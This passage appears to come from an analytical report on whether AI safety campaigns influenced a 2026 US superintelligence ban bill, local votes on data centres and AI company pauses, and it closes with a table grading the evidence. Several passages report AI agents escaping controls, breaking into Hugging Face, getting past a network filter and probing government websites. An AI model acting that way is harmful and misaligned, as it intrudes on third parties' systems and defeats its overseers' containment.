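The election makes a hearing more likely because Democrats will run the committees, but it raises the bill's chances of becoming law much less. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Landes also doubts that all Democrats would support a bill with 20-year prison sentences.

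In an interview released on 11 November, Casar said that a shorter "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI designs and builds better AI, might attract Republicans. He had posted "Ban RSI" on X a day after METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research.

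The skinny bill would drop the general pause, which is the kind of concession MIRI warns against. But ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* treats AI that improves AI as one of the main routes to superintelligence, so the skinny bill could still keep the part that matters most to ControlAI if it defined "recursive self-improvement". Reason notes that the September bill uses that term once and never defines it.

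### A vote on a data centre

In November many Americans also voted on local limits on data centres. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that 46 of 47 restrictions passed. Landes reports about 33 of roughly 45 passing. The two counts probably cover different sets of measures, but most restrictions passed in both.

Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message" when he asked the Senate in December for a pause and a ban. But Landes reports that voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. People who vote against a data centre because it might raise their electricity bills may still use ChatGPT, and vote totals don't distinguish them from people who fear extinction.

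The votes help the campaigns in a more limited way, by showing politicians that voters will sometimes act against what AI companies want, which an opinion poll can't show. Sanders had tried to link data centers to the dangers of AI in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop construction until Congress had protected the public from those dangers. Someone worried only about electricity prices could support it, but might lose interest once a company offered to pay for its own power.

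Giella also cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll reflects the campaigners' concern more directly than the ballots do, but it does not show that anyone voted because of that concern. An exit poll that asked voters for their reasons could have shown whether they did.

### Contact between campaigns and the bill

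ControlAI had the clearest opportunity to influence the text. Miotti wrote in September that ControlAI had spent months sharing a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties. He did not say that Sanders or Casar had received or used the draft.

The Sanders bill in the United States shares some ideas with ControlAI's British bill, which also regulates "precursors", including AI that does AI research. ControlAI has proposed the same 10^25 threshold, but that is weak evidence of its influence because the European Union's AI Act already used it. The Sanders bill also goes further than ControlAI wanted. It would pause nearly all frontier training, while Miotti says that his group's draft leaves other AI development free to continue.

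Miotti mentions the American bill as a sign of momentum but claims no part in it. ControlAI has claimed credit on thin evidence before, including for the Bletchley Park communiqué, so his silence makes it somewhat less likely that the group played a large role. But a lobbyist might also keep quiet so that the sponsors get the credit.

The sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, before they spoke at the Future of Life Institute's assembly on the 15th, so the assembly cannot explain the announcement. In his speech, Casar said that he too had at times held back "for fear of sounding alarmist" (Common Dreams, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and MIRI all wanted to reduce this fear. His admission is evidence that it had kept politicians quiet, but he did not say that any of the three groups had helped him overcome it.

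The bill also drew endorsements from inside the industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters from OpenAI's safety staff and from Google DeepMind, where an engineer called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that shares the concern, praised the sponsors but did not support the bill because it wanted "a more measured approach". These launch-day endorsements show support for the finished text but are little evidence of who shaped it.

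Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped controls or entered other organisations' systems. It also complained that the companies had not kept their promises to slow down if development became unsafe. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) suggests that Sanders also had an electoral motive, believing that many voters want much more aggressive action on AI. The office's stated reasons may be incomplete, because politicians may prefer to cite security incidents rather than a lobbying group.

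The incidents also cannot explain why Sen. Bernie Sanders took up the subject, since he introduced the data centre bill months before them. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, including its call for a government moratorium. The letter supplied an argument for a bill three years after the companies ignored it. Sanders might have introduced the bill without the letter, because his office also quoted several chief executives who said they would like to slow down.

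### What the companies said and did

In a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,134 AI insiders asked the US government for a way to slow AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from the company. Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. WLRN reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him.

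Some companies also paused work. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late September, it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after another agent got past a network filter. The Associated Press, however, linked that pause to agents that had probed government websites.

On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, according to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026). Common Dreams reported more broadly that Anthropic was "halting development" of its most advanced models.

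The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that OpenAI would gradually raise the limits, while Sanders would prohibit superintelligence permanently.

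None of the companies met the campaigns' main demands. Anthropic's six-week delay to one model fell far short of the halt PauseAI wants, and ControlAI thinks slowing down does nothing to prevent extinction. The delay went further than Stop the AI Race's conditional pause in one respect, because it did not depend on rivals pausing too, but the rivals did not join. A day after Amodei's announcement, Amazon released an open model with 1.1 trillion parameters, slightly above the size at which PauseAI's proposed halt would begin.

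Stop the AI Race cannot easily claim credit for the chief executives' conditional support either, because they voiced it before the group's first large march in March. Hassabis made his remark about a collective pause in January, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too.

### Incidents, staff and money

Incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. Each pause followed a failure of the company's own controls, and a company that cannot contain its agents has a practical reason to stop training them even without protests.

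Pressure from staff is a more plausible explanation for Amodei's September essay. Coxon was one of his employees, and frontier companies depend on people who can easily find work elsewhere. Campaigners may have had some influence on staff. They march outside the companies' offices and publish arguments that employees read. Coxon also consulted people in AI safety, though by his account he had already decided to leave. Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* could say whether a campaign changed their minds or whether their own work had worried them first.

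Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. AI leaders may expect the rules to hurt their competitors more. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, which gives a company that wants to be careful a commercial reason to ask for regulation. Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's delay, because the company bound itself but not its rivals, in a business where valuations depend on continued breakthroughs. Anthropic might still have given up little if the model was not ready to train. Its internal schedule from before the announcement would show whether it gave up anything.

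### How strong is each claim?

In the table, "documented" means that a text or an independent report shows that a campaign contributed to the result. "Plausible" means that there was contact, or a good reason to expect influence, but no proof. "Coincident" means the main evidence is timing. Even where a contribution is documented, the result might have happened without the campaign.

| Claimed effect | Grade | Evidence that decides the grade or could change it |
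|---|---|---|
| ControlAI produced the British bill to ban superintelligence | Documented | A law firm confirms that ControlAI wrote it |
| The 2023 pause letter helped Sanders argue for a data centre moratorium | Documented | His press release quotes the letter |
| ControlAI's draft shaped the American ban | Plausible | A dated copy of the draft, compared with the bill clause by clause |
| Campaigns made politicians less afraid to discuss extinction | Plausible | Casar's own account of why he stopped holding back |
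| ControlAI's briefings led to the Canadian hearings | Plausible | Committee records of who proposed them |
| PauseAI UK's letter led Google to give the AI Security Institute earlier access | Plausible | Google's or the institute's correspondence |
| The Future of Life Institute's assembly prompted the American ban | Coincident | The sponsors had announced the bill 12 days earlier |
| Warnings about superintelligence won the votes on data centres | Coincident | Exit polls that asked for voters' reasons |
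| Campaigns led chief executives to call for a slower pace | Coincident | Testimony from executives or from staff who pressed them |
| Campaigns led companies to pause training | Coincident | Internal records from before each pause |
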